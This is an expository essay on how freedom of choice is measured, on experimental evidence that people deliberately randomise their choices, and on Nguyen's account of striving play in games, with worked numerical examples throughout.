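Sen objected to the no-choice axiom itself. Suppose he wants to walk home from the office. He has one option whether he may only walk or may only hop home on one leg, so the axiom implies that he is equally free in both cases. He thought this absurd, because a judgement about freedom cannot ignore what people want.

Using a person's own preferences, however, risks returning to the view that only her best option matters. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested considering all the preferences that a reasonable person might have in her position. They called an option significant if at least one such person would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise makes no difference. If no reasonable person cares about the colour of a car, a blue car adds nothing to a red one, while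 a train may add a good deal.

But Jones and Sugden kept the no-choice axiom, and Sen's example of walking home shows that they could not do so consistently. Every reasonable person would rather walk than hop, so adding walking to a menu of only hopping increases freedom. By the no-choice axiom, hopping alone offers as much freedom as walking alone. Walking alone, in turn, offers as much freedom as walking and hopping together, because hopping is an insignificant addition. The menu with both options would therefore have to offer more freedom than itself.

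Dropping the no-choice axiom removes the contradiction, but Sugden later found a problem with significance too. Someone may have to think hard to choose among three careers, none of which is clearly best. If she is then offered a fourth that is obviously better than the others, she no longer has to think hard. The fourth career is significant, but adding it leaves her less scope for the kind of choosing that Mill valued.

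Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting only the options that at least one reasonable person would rank best or tied for best. This rule excludes hopping whenever walking is available. It still counts two cars that differ only in colour as two options, even if nobody prefers one colour to the other.

Other economists keep the count and add a separate measure of how good the best option is. If a person prefers x to y and y to z, a rule that puts quality first ranks a menu of x alone above a menu of y and z, while a rule that puts number first does the reverse. A rule can also trade number off against quality, but then adding the same option to two menus can reverse their ranking. In an example from Foster, one menu has three options and a best option of quality 7, and another has four options and a best option of quality 5. Averaging number and quality gives 5 and 4.5, so the first menu ranks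 higher. Adding an option of quality 8 to both menus changes the averages to 6 and 6.5, so the second ranks higher.

Nicolas Gravel ranked pairs, each made up of a menu and the option chosen from it, so that the same option could be worth more when chosen from a better menu. Barberà and colleagues report that he proved that certain axioms for combining freedom and preference are inconsistent. His proof assumes that one menu offers more freedom than another only if it contains every option on the other and at least one more.

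A small example shows how this assumption can lead to a contradiction. Someone likes tea and cocoa equally and prefers both to water. Having cocoa with no alternative seems as good as having tea with no alternative. It also seems as good as having tea when water was available, because the drinks are equally good and neither menu contains the other. So the two ways of having tea must be equally good. But having tea when water was available involves more freedom, so it should be better. The contradiction depends on treating menus as equally free whenever neither contains the other. Counting options avoids it, since tea and water are two options and cocoa is only one. Barberà and colleagues consider Gravel's assumption highly restrictive and think his result is less serious than it first appears.

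### Suppes and uncertainty

The philosopher Patrick Suppes also began with menus. His *Maximizing freedom of decision* gives axioms for when one set of acts is at least as free as another. In *The nature and measurement of freedom* (1996), he proposed measuring freedom by uncertainty about what people will do. A standard measure of such uncertainty is entropy, which comes from physics and communication theory. The entropy of a person's choice, in bits, is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the paths she could take, where p is the probability that she takes a given path.

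Two equally likely paths have an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. If someone takes one path 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. Counting gives two options in both cases.

Suppes used the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next choice for someone who knows all the earlier ones. This matters for people with habits:

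| Evening walks | Number of paths | Entropy rate (bits per walk) |
|---|---|---|
| Two paths, equally likely each evening | 2 | 1 |
| Two paths, one taken 90 per cent of the time | 2 | 0.47 |
| Two paths, taken strictly in turn | 2 | 0 |
| Four paths, equally likely each evening | 4 | 2 |

(Except where the walker takes the paths in turn, each evening's choice is independent of the others.)

*The Application of Entropy to the Measurement of Social and Economic Freedom* (1979) had already linked entropy with liberty, remarking that people often give unpredictability the "sacred name" of liberty. The measure makes most sense for whole societies. In *Rationality habits and freedom*, Suppes counts uncertainty in elections and markets among the most important features of a free society, and an election whose winner everyone knows in advance is often a sham. *Measuring consumer freedom* (2021)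 applies a related kind of entropy to US consumer spending. On its index, freedom of choice stagnated between 2004 and 2009 and then rose substantially, because people bought more kinds of goods and spread their money more evenly among them.

The entropy measure gives odd results for a single person. A woman who loves the river path and takes it nine evenings in ten scores less than half as much as a woman who chooses between the same two paths by tossing a coin. If the first woman came to love the river even more and chose its path more often, her measured freedom would fall further, even though both paths stayed open. Suppes himself thought other measures could supplement entropy.

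### Sen on the act of choosing

Counting options or measuring their entropy leaves out what it is like to be the person who chooses. Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) brings this into the theory of preference. In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party sees which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but left to choose for herself, she takes another chair because it would be rude to rush for the best one. Sen calls this chooser dependence, meaning that her ranking of the chairs depends on who chooses.

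How a person ranks two options may depend on what else is on offer. This is called menu dependence. Someone who prefers mangoes to apples may politely take an apple when only one mango is left in the basket, but a mango when there are two. An added option can also change a choice by revealing something about the person who offers it. Someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea might go home instead if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine.

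People who go home when the options are tea, cocaine or going home, but choose tea when cocaine is removed, break a basic rule of consistency. The rule says that an option chosen from a larger menu should still be chosen from a smaller one that contains it. No utility function that assigns a fixed number to each option can reproduce both choices.

Sen still thinks these people may be maximising. He distinguishes a culmination outcome, such as sitting in the best chair, from a comprehensive outcome, such as sitting there because the host insisted. The guest prefers the best chair when the host assigns it and another chair when she has to choose. This redescribes the outcomes, but the guest herself would recognise the new distinctions.

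If the description of an outcome includes the menu and the act of choosing, choices from one menu imply nothing about choices from another unless the theory also specifies how menus matter. An economist who sees a guest take a hard chair can't conclude that she finds it comfortable, because she may have taken it to be polite. Such descriptions also make it harder to measure utility with lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method needs preferences between lotteries over all the outcomes, but a lottery can't easily offer "having politely chosen the hard chair myself" as a prize, since a guest who wins a chair in a lottery has not chosen it.

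Sen also does not require preferences to be complete. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves because it can't decide between two haystacks. For Sen, maximising requires only choosing something that is not worse than any alternative, so the donkey could have eaten either haystack even if it couldn't compare them. A walker who cannot rank two streets may likewise take either and still be maximising in Sen's sense. But without a complete ranking, no single utility function can represent her preferences.

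Sen warns against reading too much into a formal representation, even where one exists. A person who follows the rule "never take the last mango" can be described as if she had a preference against taking it. The description may fit her choices perfectly even if she isn't pursuing anything by following the rule.

### Having many options and acting spontaneously

A walker with forty possible routes home could list them all, compare the views and the traffic, and take the best. She would have plenty of freedom on most of these measures, but her walk would not be spontaneous. Another walker might have only two routes and take one simply because she feels like it. The number of routes describes a walker's situation before she chooses, so it doesn't measure spontaneity, which depends on how she chooses.

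People still need some options to act on a whim, but beyond that point, more may not help. Suppose the family on holiday aimed to have as many options as possible. They could reserve a dozen outings that they were free to cancel, but would then have to spend breakfast choosing between them. On Mill's argument, this might do them good because difficult choices exercise the mind, but it would not give them the empty day they wanted.

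Comprehensive outcomes come closer, because "taking the left-hand street on a whim" can count as a different outcome from "taking it after careful comparison". A utility function could then fit what the walker does but, like the pianist's neighbour, she would no longer be acting on a whim if she consulted it.

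## Preferring a coin flip to one's best option

A walker who doesn't want to consult a utility function at every corner could toss a coin. Under expected utility theory, this is rational only if she likes both streets equally. Suppose turning left is worth 10 to her and turning right is worth 8. The toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9, which is less than turning left. A biased coin is also worth less than 10 if there is any chance it will send her right.

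The independence axiom gives the same result without numbers. If she prefers left to right, she must prefer an even lottery between left and left to an even lottery between right and left. The first lottery is just left and the second is the toss, so she must prefer left to the toss. Someone who strictly prefers the toss to both streets violates this axiom and also a weaker condition called betweenness, under which a lottery between two options is never better than the better one or worse than the worse one.

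### The same question three times in a row

People who face the same choice more than once often choose differently. Economists usually attribute this to changing tastes or mistakes. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people vary their choices on purpose. Eighty students in Los Angeles chose between pairs of lotteries whose prizes depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In one question, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, and the second paid 16 tokens on two faces and 94 on the other two. Each token was worth five cents, and only one of these choices, picked at random, counted for payment.

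At first the repetitions came far apart and without warning, and 90 per cent of the students gave different answers to at least one repeated question. Later they knowingly answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and 71 per cent still changed their answer at least once. On the difficult questions they took a median of seven seconds to answer the first time and two seconds for each repetition, about as long as it takes to move the mouse.

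Only one choice counted, so switching could not spread the risk over several payments. A student who picked one lottery twice and the other once gave herself a two-thirds chance of playing the first. Some students may have missed this. One wrote that varying the options increased the chance of getting more tokens, but no mixture of two lotteries pays more on average than the better of them.

The students could also pay one token to have the computer toss a coin to choose between the lotteries, and 29 per cent did so at least once. This is harder to explain as indifference, because a student who found the lotteries equally good would have picked either one and kept the token.

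Almost all the switching occurred on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. A small difference in average payout was not enough to cause it. In one question, one lottery paid 17 tokens on every face, and the other paid 17 on two faces and 18 on the others. The averages differed by half a token, but only 6 per cent of students switched when the repetitions were far apart. In another question, one lottery had prizes of 38 and 77, and the other had prizes of 16 and 94. The averages differed by 7.25 tokens, and 39 per cent switched.

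Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the switching was deliberate, but they grant that this assumes tastes stay fixed between consecutive repetitions. In shorter experiments, 13 of 26 students switched when the stakes were ten times higher, as did 34 per cent of students choosing between payments on different dates and 42 per cent of those dividing money among three people. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent switching and found that it was related to conflicts between the lotteries' salient attributes, such as the probabilities of their most extreme outcomes. Neither task difficulty nor cognitive load could explain it.

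### Contradictory university applications

Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Flipping a Coin*, looked for the same behaviour in a far more important decision. Applicants for medicine and five other subjects in Germany had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time. A central clearinghouse used one ranking to place some of the applicants with the best school grades. Applicants still without a place went on to later rounds, and in the last round the clearinghouse used another ranking and the universities' own criteria.

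Of 224,016 first-time applicants, 64 per cent submitted different rankings for these two rounds. Many had tactical reasons, such as leaving out a university that was sure to reject them in the first round. Dwenger and colleagues excluded everyone who might have had such a reason, or for whom one of the rankings hardly mattered. Of the remaining 8,508 applicants, 14 per cent had still submitted contradictory rankings.

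Placement data were available for 757 of the applicants who had contradicted themselves. If their ranking for the last round was their true one, 66 per cent of them got their first choice, but 87 per cent would have if they had submitted that ranking for both rounds.

Because the rules were complicated, some applicants may have misunderstood them. Dwenger and colleagues therefore ran simpler experiments with shopping vouchers. In one, students chose twice between a Starbucks voucher and an Amazon voucher, each worth 19 euros. The first choice had a 60 per cent chance of counting and the second a 40 per cent chance. 28 per cent of students chose a different voucher each time. When other students could pick a 60/40 lottery between the vouchers directly, 53 per cent did so. These lotteries were free, so unlike the costly coin, they do not rule out that students were indifferent between the vouchers.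 The published version of the study, *Flipping a coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2018), adds a survey of university applicants that supports the view that they chose randomness intentionally.

### Hedging, regret and fairness

Someone might prefer a lottery to both of its prizes for several reasons. She may be hedging because she is unsure of her own tastes. If she can't tell whether the safer or the riskier lottery suits her better, a mixture will not be too bad either way. Of the students who switched in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, 79 per cent said they had done so deliberately, and about 70 per cent of these mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options.

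Dwenger and colleagues prefer an explanation based on responsibility. A person who picks one university and later finds that another would have suited her better may blame herself. If she let a coin decide between them, she can blame the coin, since it could have landed the other way. A person averse to responsibility will accept a somewhat worse prospect to avoid this kind of regret.

Comparing the voucher experiments gives some support to this view. Choosing twice and picking a lottery directly could produce the same odds, so someone who only wanted to hedge had no reason to do one more than the other. Picking a lottery makes it plainer that chance will decide, and nearly twice as many students picked one as switched between their two choices. But the theory of responsibility aversion had not predicted a difference either, and only about one in ten of the deliberate switchers in Los Angeles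 mentioned wanting to delegate the decision.

Fairness is a third possible motive. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children. In Dwenger and colleagues' retelling, she tosses a coin even though she would rather one particular child had the treat. She values giving both children a chance, and she does not want to toss the coin again once it has landed. Utility theory can accommodate her preference if "the treat after a fair toss" and "the treat as the favourite" count as different outcomes. Broome's rule permits this, since fairness is a good reason to prefer one to the other.

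*Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, an overview of later research by Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), suggests that fairness matters when other people are involved. In one experiment, people could keep €7.50 and leave another person nothing, take €5 each, or let a coin decide. About a third chose to randomise, compared with only 6 per cent when both options were goods for themselves, money or a mug. But fairness can't explain why the students paid for a coin toss between two lotteries of their own, since nobody else stood to gain or lose.

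For private choices, the evidence fits hedging best, because people randomise when each option is attractive in a different way and hardly ever when one is plainly better. Regret remains a possible explanation, since it is also more likely when a choice is difficult. In an early result in the overview, people who liked randomising over gains disliked it over losses. Neither explanation easily accounts for this, since losses seem at least as good a reason to hedge or to fear regret. The overview also mentions that people may randomise because they cannot compare the options, in which case their preferences are incomplete, like those of Sen's walker who could not rank two streets.

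### Choosing the odds

Theorists have made room for these findings by changing what a person chooses. Instead of picking an option, she picks the probability with which she will take each one. The economists Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki proposed a model called perturbed utility, in which she chooses the probabilities p(x) to maximise

Σ p(x)u(x) − Σ c(p(x)).

The first sum is ordinary expected utility. The second is a penalty that rises more and more steeply as any one option's probability grows, so concentrating on a single option is penalized more than spreading the probabilities.

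Suppose left is worth 10 and right 8, and the penalty for each option is 2p², where p is the probability of choosing it. Turning left for certain scores 10 − 2 = 8. A fair coin toss scores 9 − 2 × (0.25 + 0.25), which is also 8. Turning left three times in four scores 9.5 − 2 × (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 8.25, the highest possible score. With this penalty, the walker will randomise whenever the two streets differ in utility by less than 4, and will favour the better one.

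That agrees with another voucher experiment, in which students who put different prizes at the top of two lists tended to put their favourite on the list that gave them the better chance of getting it. It is harder to reconcile with the token results. If the penalty is the same for every question and utility roughly follows the average payout, people should randomise more when the averages differ by half a token than by seven, but they did the opposite.

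The cautious stochastic choice model, by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, does better here. As Agranov and Ortoleva present it, a person has a whole set W of utility functions over money. For each function v in the set, she works out the lottery's certainty equivalent, meaning the sum of money that v ranks exactly as high as the lottery. She then values the lottery p at the lowest of these sums:

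V(p) = min over v in W of v⁻¹(Eₚ(v)).

Here Eₚ(v) is the expected utility of p according to v, and v⁻¹ converts it back into money. She then considers every mixture of the options and picks the one with the highest V.

For example, lottery A pays $30 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, while lottery B pays $14 with probability 3/4 and otherwise $50. In one of her utility functions, each of the first ten dollars counts double, so A has an expected utility of 3/4 × 40 = 30, the same as $20 for certain. In her other function, each dollar above thirty counts as half.

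| | Lottery A | Lottery B | Fair toss between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten dollars count double | $20 | $23 | $21.50 |
| Dollars above thirty count half | $22.50 | $20.50 | $21.50 |
| Lowest value, V | $20 | $20.50 | $21.50 |

She prefers the toss to either lottery because each lottery scores badly on one of her functions, while the toss scores fairly well on both. If one lottery always paid at least as much as the other and sometimes more, every function in the set would rank it higher, and she would not randomise. The model therefore explains why the students rarely switched when they chose between 17 tokens for certain and a lottery paying 17 or 18.

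The model also predicts that people who randomise will tend to give extra weight to certainty in other choices. This pattern, known as the Allais paradox, also violates independence. Agranov and Ortoleva found a weak correlation, about 0.2, between randomising and this pattern.

In both models, a person still maximises something and has a complete and transitive ranking of the available odds. Both drop independence, and the cautious model also drops the assumption of a single utility function. They predict how often she will turn left, but not which way she will turn this evening.

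A model may fit those frequencies perfectly without explaining them. Perturbed utility with an entropy-based penalty gives the same frequencies as a standard model in which tastes fluctuate at random and nobody wants to toss a coin. The experiments had to repeat questions in a row and charge for the coin because frequencies alone could not distinguish between the two models.

### Randomness without whim

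People can have good reasons to act at random that have nothing to do with whim. *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) accepts the argument that a coin toss never has higher expected utility than the best option, but points out that this argument assumes an agent with unlimited time and memory. A footballer taking a penalty may have no time to work out which way the goalkeeper will dive. Choosing left or right at random at least guarantees him an even chance of picking the side the goalkeeper leaves open.

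Icard's more surprising argument is that randomising can help someone with limited memory even if deliberation takes her no time or effort. In one example, a driver will pass 35 stop signs. Each time she drives through one, she has a 10 per cent chance of getting a ticket, which costs 20. Stopping wears out the car, and K stops cost 1.1ᴷ in total. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, at an expected cost of about 27.1, but this requires keeping count. If she can't remember what she did at earlier signs, the only fixed rules she can follow are to stop every time, which costs 28.1, or never to stop, which costs 70 in expected fines. Driving through each sign with a probability of 10 per cent has an expected cost of about 27.4, which is better than either rule.

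The coin helps her because, without a memory, she could not otherwise mix stopping and driving on in this way. Pigeons seem to use randomness similarly. In an experiment that Icard describes, they earned food by pecking two keys so that all short sequences of left and right came up equally often. They learned the simplest regular patterns that achieved this, but when the pattern had to be eight pecks long, nearly all ended up pecking more or less at random.

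The driver is following a policy, so she isn't being spontaneous, and she would have no use for the coin if she could remember what she had done. The students who thought for seven seconds and then clicked through the repetitions also seem to have been carrying out a plan.

Icard sets aside cases in which people value randomness for itself, but he remarks that someone who randomises gives up authorship of the act, and perhaps responsibility for it. A person who fears regret may want exactly this, so whether choosing at random can be justified matters even to people with no interest in games of strategy. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman 2020) considers several justifications and concludes that the practice is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences.

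Someone acting on a whim loses something if she leaves the choice to a coin toss. The walker who turns left because she feels like it would be annoyed if she had to turn right because of a coin. On the philosopher Jonathan Gingerich's account, spontaneous activity has to feel like one's own, and a turn settled by a coin toss might not. She could still act on a whim by tossing the coin, or by ignoring the result because she has noticed which way she was hoping it would fall.

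Spontaneous behaviour need not be random either. Anyone who knows the retired teacher's habits can predict when he will improvise. His neighbour could make her playing unpredictable by rolling a die for each note, but she would then be following the rolls rather than playing spontaneously.

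## Game players who take up a goal for the sake of pursuing it

A golfer wants the ball in the hole but, oddly, refuses the easiest way of getting it there. Someone who only wanted it in the hole would carry it there and drop it in. The golfer stands a few hundred metres away and hits it with a club, past sand and water. Her play isn't random or whimsical, since she aims carefully and tries to use as few strokes as possible, much as Rico Medellin tried to beat his best time on the assembly line.

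The philosopher Bernard Suits accounted for this in *The Grasshopper* (1978) with a definition of game playing in four parts. ("Lusory" comes from the Latin word for play.)

- Prelusory goal: the players try to bring about a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the rules. In golf, this is the ball being in the hole.
- Lusory means: they use only means that the rules permit. A golfer may strike the ball with a club.
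- Constitutive rules: the rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. A golfer may not carry, throw or kick the ball to the hole.
- Lusory attitude: the players accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible. The golfer doesn't think that clubs work better than hands. She keeps her hands off the ball because otherwise she would not be playing golf.

Suits also defined playing a game more briefly as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *Games and the art of agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen builds on this definition but agrees with critics that it leaves out some games, such as role-playing games in which the players face no obstacles and simply make up a story together. He treats the definition as describing one kind of game playing, which is also the kind that looks most like maximising.

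### Striving play and disposable ends

Nguyen distinguishes two reasons for trying to win. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or, like a professional poker player, for what winning brings. A striving player tries to win for the sake of the struggle, which she may value for itself or for some further benefit. Someone who runs marathons for her health is a striving player, since she gets what she wants even if she finishes last. Many people play for both reasons at once.

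A striving player reverses the usual relation between means and ends by choosing a goal for the sake of the activity of pursuing it. If the golfer is a striving player, she takes up the goal of getting the ball into the hole because pursuing it involves walking, aiming and swinging a club. Nguyen calls such a goal a disposable end. He describes friends who open a new board game and learn that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. They had never cared about green tokens, but during the game the thought of stealing someone's pile makes them sweat. Afterwards they stop caring and sweep the tokens into a plastic bag.

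Nguyen's own racquetball games are one piece of evidence that not everyone who tries to win simply wants to win. He and his wife are evenly matched, and he imagines a professional offering free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept, but Nguyen could quite reasonably refuse, because the lessons would spoil the couple's games.

Nguyen also argues from what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if you try to win but are most fun when you fail. In Twister, players try to keep their balance, and the best moment comes when they all fall on top of each other. In Bag On Your Head, everyone stumbles about with a paper bag over their head, trying to pull off other people's bags. The last person still wearing one has won, and the others try not to laugh while she works this out. Falling over on purpose would not be funny, so the players have to try to succeed. But success can't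 be their purpose, since they came for the failure. An achievement player could join in and laugh, but she would be laughing at losing what she was playing for. Nguyen concludes that stupid games make sense only if striving play is possible.

### A player with two utility functions

Suppose a chess player has time for one game this evening and can choose between two opponents.

| Opponent | Her chance of winning | Worth of the struggle to her |
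|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 8 |
| Weak | 95% | 2 |

The player chooses her opponent using an outer utility function that depends only on the struggle. It assigns 8 to the even opponent and 2 to the weak one, so she chooses the even one. Once the game begins, she uses an inner function, which assigns 1 to winning and 0 to anything else. If she had used the inner function to choose her opponent, she would have picked the weak one, because her chance of winning would have been 0.95 instead of 0.5.

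The chess player's moves alone would not show that she has two functions. In *The opacity of play*, Nguyen (2021) accepts the philosopher Stephanie Patridge's point that a fully absorbed striving player and an achievement player behave identically during a game. They differ outside it, for instance when an athlete who is still winning quits because she has stopped enjoying her sport. The choice of opponent gives similar evidence. If the chess player valued winning at w, in addition to the struggle, the even opponent would be worth 8 + 0.5w and the weak one 2 + 0.95w, so she would switch to the weak opponent once w passed about 13.3. Choosing the even one therefore limits how much winning can matter to her, though it doesn't prove that she is indifferent to it.

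Now suppose she chooses her moves by the outer function. She has already had a struggle worth 8 when she sees a checkmate. There is no clock, and she won't get another game tonight. Checkmate would leave her with 8, while a pointless rook move that let her opponent escape would add struggle worth 1, for a total of 9, so she moves the rook. If she finds another checkmate later, the same reasoning applies. Under the inner function, she would checkmate, because that scores 1 and any move that doesn't make winning certain scores less.

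Nguyen tells of a friend's ten-year-old son who was beating his father at Monopoly. Whenever the father was about to lose, the boy gave him free money to bankrupt him again. Nguyen thinks the story is funny because the boy has missed something essential about playing games. An adult who reasoned this way would have to worry about winning too soon as well as about losing, and avoid any devastating move that made the rest of the game easy, and she could never feel gripped by a desperate struggle.

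If the chess player held back like this all evening, the game might be worth only 3 to her. Playing by the inner function therefore scores higher on the outer function, at 8, than playing by the outer function itself. This is why Nguyen holds that a player who wants to be absorbed must put her ulterior purpose out of mind, as people must with other goals they can't reach by aiming at them. During the game, she must treat winning almost as a final end.

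### One function over whole games

A defender of utility theory can redescribe the outcomes as whole histories of the evening, including what the player was trying to do, and replace the two functions with one that ranks these histories.

| History | Value |
|---|---|
| Even opponent, she plays to win throughout | 8 |
| Even opponent, she refuses checkmate at the end | 4 |
| Even opponent, she holds back all game | 3 |
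| Weak opponent, she plays to win throughout | 2 |

This function fits her choice of opponent and correctly predicts that she will take the checkmate. The new distinctions are also reasonable by Broome's rule, since a real contest differs from a fake one in a way that could justify a preference. But the function can't just add up the struggle, or refusing checkmate would again score 9. It has to give a lower value to evenings on which she stopped trying to win, and we can't tell which evenings those are without knowing which moves a person trying to win would make. The single function therefore still contains the inner function.

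The single function also gives a poor account of what she is doing. She moved her queen because it was checkmate. She plays chess wholeheartedly because evenings spent that way are worth more to her than other evenings, but she wasn't thinking about the quality of her evening when she moved. The single function ranks the results correctly, but only the pair of functions shows that she took up one goal for the sake of pursuing it and will drop it when the game ends.

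The single function is a better guide than the outer one, because a player who consulted it before each move would at least make the right moves. But she would still be thinking about her evening instead of the position, and would probably lose some of the absorption that made the evening worth 8.

### Whether players really want to win

The pair of functions would be misleading if striving players only pretended to want to win. Nguyen contrasts these players with a con man who pretends to love a millionaire. The con man does whatever will get him the money, even when it harms the millionaire. Nguyen also considers children who make believe that tree stumps are bears. If they actually wanted to escape from bears, they would leave the forest, but they run towards more stumps. A chess player's goal of winning, by contrast, directly determines what she does and, when she makes a mistake, what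 she should have done.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram gives another reason for doubt. He argued in *Practical Induction* (1997) that nobody can acquire a real desire just because it would be useful to have. He imagined a car salesman who takes a pill to make himself want moon-roofs, so that he can sell them with enthusiasm. When he later loses his job and can buy a car with a moon-roof at a discount, he remembers why he took the pill and sees no reason to pay for one. Nguyen replies that the salesman needed only to have the desire, whereas a striving player needs to act on hers, since she can't have the struggle without trying to win. Her reason for acquiring the desire is therefore also a reason to act on it.

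Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, doubts that such arguments can settle whether the player's desire to win is real. Someone who thinks the desire is a pretence can accept that winning fills the player's attention and makes her heart race. A cinema-goer's heart also races at a monster, but he doesn't flee the theatre, and many philosophers conclude that he isn't really afraid. Likewise, the striving player doesn't do everything outside the game that she would if she really wanted to win, such as taking lessons. The pretence theory is also simpler, because it needs only one agent who pretends, while Nguyen describes a temporary agent nested inside a lasting one.

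Both theories predict the same choice of opponent and the same moves, so we can't tell from the chess player's behaviour which is right. Camp still urges Nguyen to keep his view that the desire is real. But she disputes an assumption she thinks he shares with the pretence theory, that players seal off their motives in a game from their motives in life.

### Motives that leak into the game

Camp accepts that players sometimes shut out their other concerns during a game but thinks this is fairly rare. In her experience, even skilled and engaged players notice how the others feel, and this affects which moves attract them. Players also feel responsible for what they do in a game. In Brenda Romero's board game *Train*, players move yellow pieces efficiently across the board and then realise that the pieces represent prisoners on their way to concentration camps. Camp adds that players who become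 wholly absorbed may have slipped into achievement play without noticing. She suggests thinking of people as chameleons who change as they move between settings, with no fixed self supervising from outside the game.

Adrian Currie, another of Nguyen's commentators, gives an example that supports her. People are playing Bag On Your Head at a party when a rich friend offers his collection of Fabergé eggs to the winner. The game becomes serious and stops being fun. If the players had already cared only about winning, the prize should have made no difference. Nguyen grants that party games are often like this, but says he only meant to show that complete absorption is possible. He thinks it occurs mainly at events such as chess tournaments, where people gather to play hard.

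*Games Unlike Life* (Nguyen 2023) adds that game players need to set aside only some of their reasons. Basketball players must ignore their friendships with people on the other team, but they may play flashily or carefully. In board games, Nguyen enjoys making wild, over-ambitious moves and improvising when they go wrong, while his friend Andrew makes plans that nobody can interrupt. An inner function may therefore need terms for style as well as for winning.

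Players sometimes act on the reasons they were supposed to set aside. For example, a kind opponent may let a newcomer's early mistake pass because exploiting it would ruin her evening. Patridge objected that a fully absorbed player could not do this. Nguyen answers with what he calls a flickering agent, who is absorbed for most of the game but occasionally steps back, checks on the game, and changes her goal or limits her methods before returning to play. She might rule out one line of attack and then play as hard as ever. She may check during a pause in play or when she sees a miserable face. Nguyen compares the lasting agent to a computer's operating system, which runs in the background and takes over when something goes wrong.

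In the chess example, a flickering player would use the outer function to adjust the inner one, not to rank moves. This seems true to how people play, but it makes the model harder to test. Unless the model specifies when she will step back, any mixture of ruthless and gentle moves will fit it.

Players can also fail to step back from a game's goal. Nguyen admits that his attachment to the computer game *Civilization IV* almost ended his career. He would shut the game down, curse and immediately start it again. Such a player is also at some risk of what he calls value capture, in which a simple outside measure replaces a person's richer values.

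Ferrero (2021), in *Games and The Fluidity of Layered Agency*, endorses Nguyen's account but considers a different difficulty. He imagines a woman who has to walk round a mountain to rejoin her team. She can't see the team, so for now she treats getting round the mountain as her goal. If the team suddenly came into view, the sight would normally confirm that she was going the right way. But when a striving player remembers her ulterior purpose, she sees that checkmate matters only as a means to the struggle. This may weaken her interest in checkmate, and Ferrero finds an "air of paradox" in that.

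He answers that a striving game combines the goal of winning, which guides the player, with the goal of striving, which justifies her playing. She can achieve the second only by being absorbed in the first. Someone who understands this can reflect on the arrangement and still endorse it. The chess player who compares 8 with 3 therefore has reason to go back to playing for checkmate.

Ferrero also distinguishes two kinds of absorption. A person setting out the pieces is absorbed in the project of having a game but not yet in winning it. If she later pauses to ask whether the game is providing a good struggle, she is no longer absorbed in winning but remains committed to the game. An emergency interrupts both kinds of absorption, and she must then abandon even an excellent game. Nguyen called the paper a "lovely extension" of his account.

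### Fixed goals and the choice of a game

Camp thinks Nguyen portrays games as too unlike life. In *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, the companion commentary in the same journal, Millgram (2023) instead stresses how unlike life they are, though he too says he isn't objecting. Nguyen had described the world's games as a library of ways of acting that people can try out. Millgram warns that this library is unrepresentative because it contains only ways of acting that make for a playable game.

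A chess player can't negotiate the goal by proposing that weakening the king should be enough, and if she arranges her pawns in a pattern because it's pretty, she is no longer really playing chess. The rules also limit what can count against a move. Danger to her queen counts, but the thought that castles are ugly relics of feudalism doesn't. Outside games, almost anything may turn out to matter. Millgram, for example, wrote his commentary in quarantine at the start of a trip he would not have made had he foreseen the quarantine. Noticing that something matters may lead a person to change her ultimate goals.

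The inner function works so well partly because the rules of chess fix the player's goal in advance, which rarely happens elsewhere. Nguyen remarks that classical economics' assumption of identically rational, self-interested competitors is probably false of life but exactly right for many games.

In reply to Millgram, Nguyen argues that people deliberate about goals when they choose between games. A small change in a game's goal can change the whole activity. In many board games, players try to collect the most goods, but in Reiner Knizia's *Tigris & Euphrates*, a player's score is the number of goods in her weakest category. If one player has 9, 8 and 1 goods in three categories and another has 3 in each, the first has more goods in total, 18 to 9, but the second wins by 3 to 1. Players therefore worry about their own weaknesses and attack those of others. Someone who tries both kinds of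 game can ask which kind of struggle she prefers, and so which inner function is worth adopting.

People's reasons for playing can also change. Nguyen describes a climber who climbs a route to improve her footwork and discovers that she enjoys moving gracefully. The chess player may likewise have to play the evenly matched opponent before she knows that the struggle is worth 8. Her outer function would then result partly from playing and could not have guided her first choice.

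Millgram anticipated the reply and thinks it is correct but incomplete. He points out that most visitors to a library go straight to the book they want instead of exploring the shelves. Nguyen agrees that the benefit depends on playing many different games and reflecting on them. Someone who had to play a single game all her life would get no practice in choosing goals.

### Play without a game

A child building with Lego is playing, but, as Millgram observes, we don't say that she is playing a game. The philosopher Michael Ridge thinks that play itself needs an account. His *Fun and (striving) games* (2021) is a response to Nguyen's book on games. Nguyen reports that Ridge defines playful activity as "unscripted activity for the fun of it". Fun includes feeling safe, being amused and enjoying incongruity, and its function is to encourage people to experiment where it is safe.

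By this definition, two friends skimming stones are playing, though not in a game. A professional who competes in a tournament only for the prize money is taking part in a game but isn't playing. A golfer who tries odd shots for fun may be playing and taking part in a game at once. In *Illusory attitudes and the playful stoic*, Ridge calls this kind of play "playing full-stop". He finds a psychological tension between it and earnest competition, but no logical contradiction.

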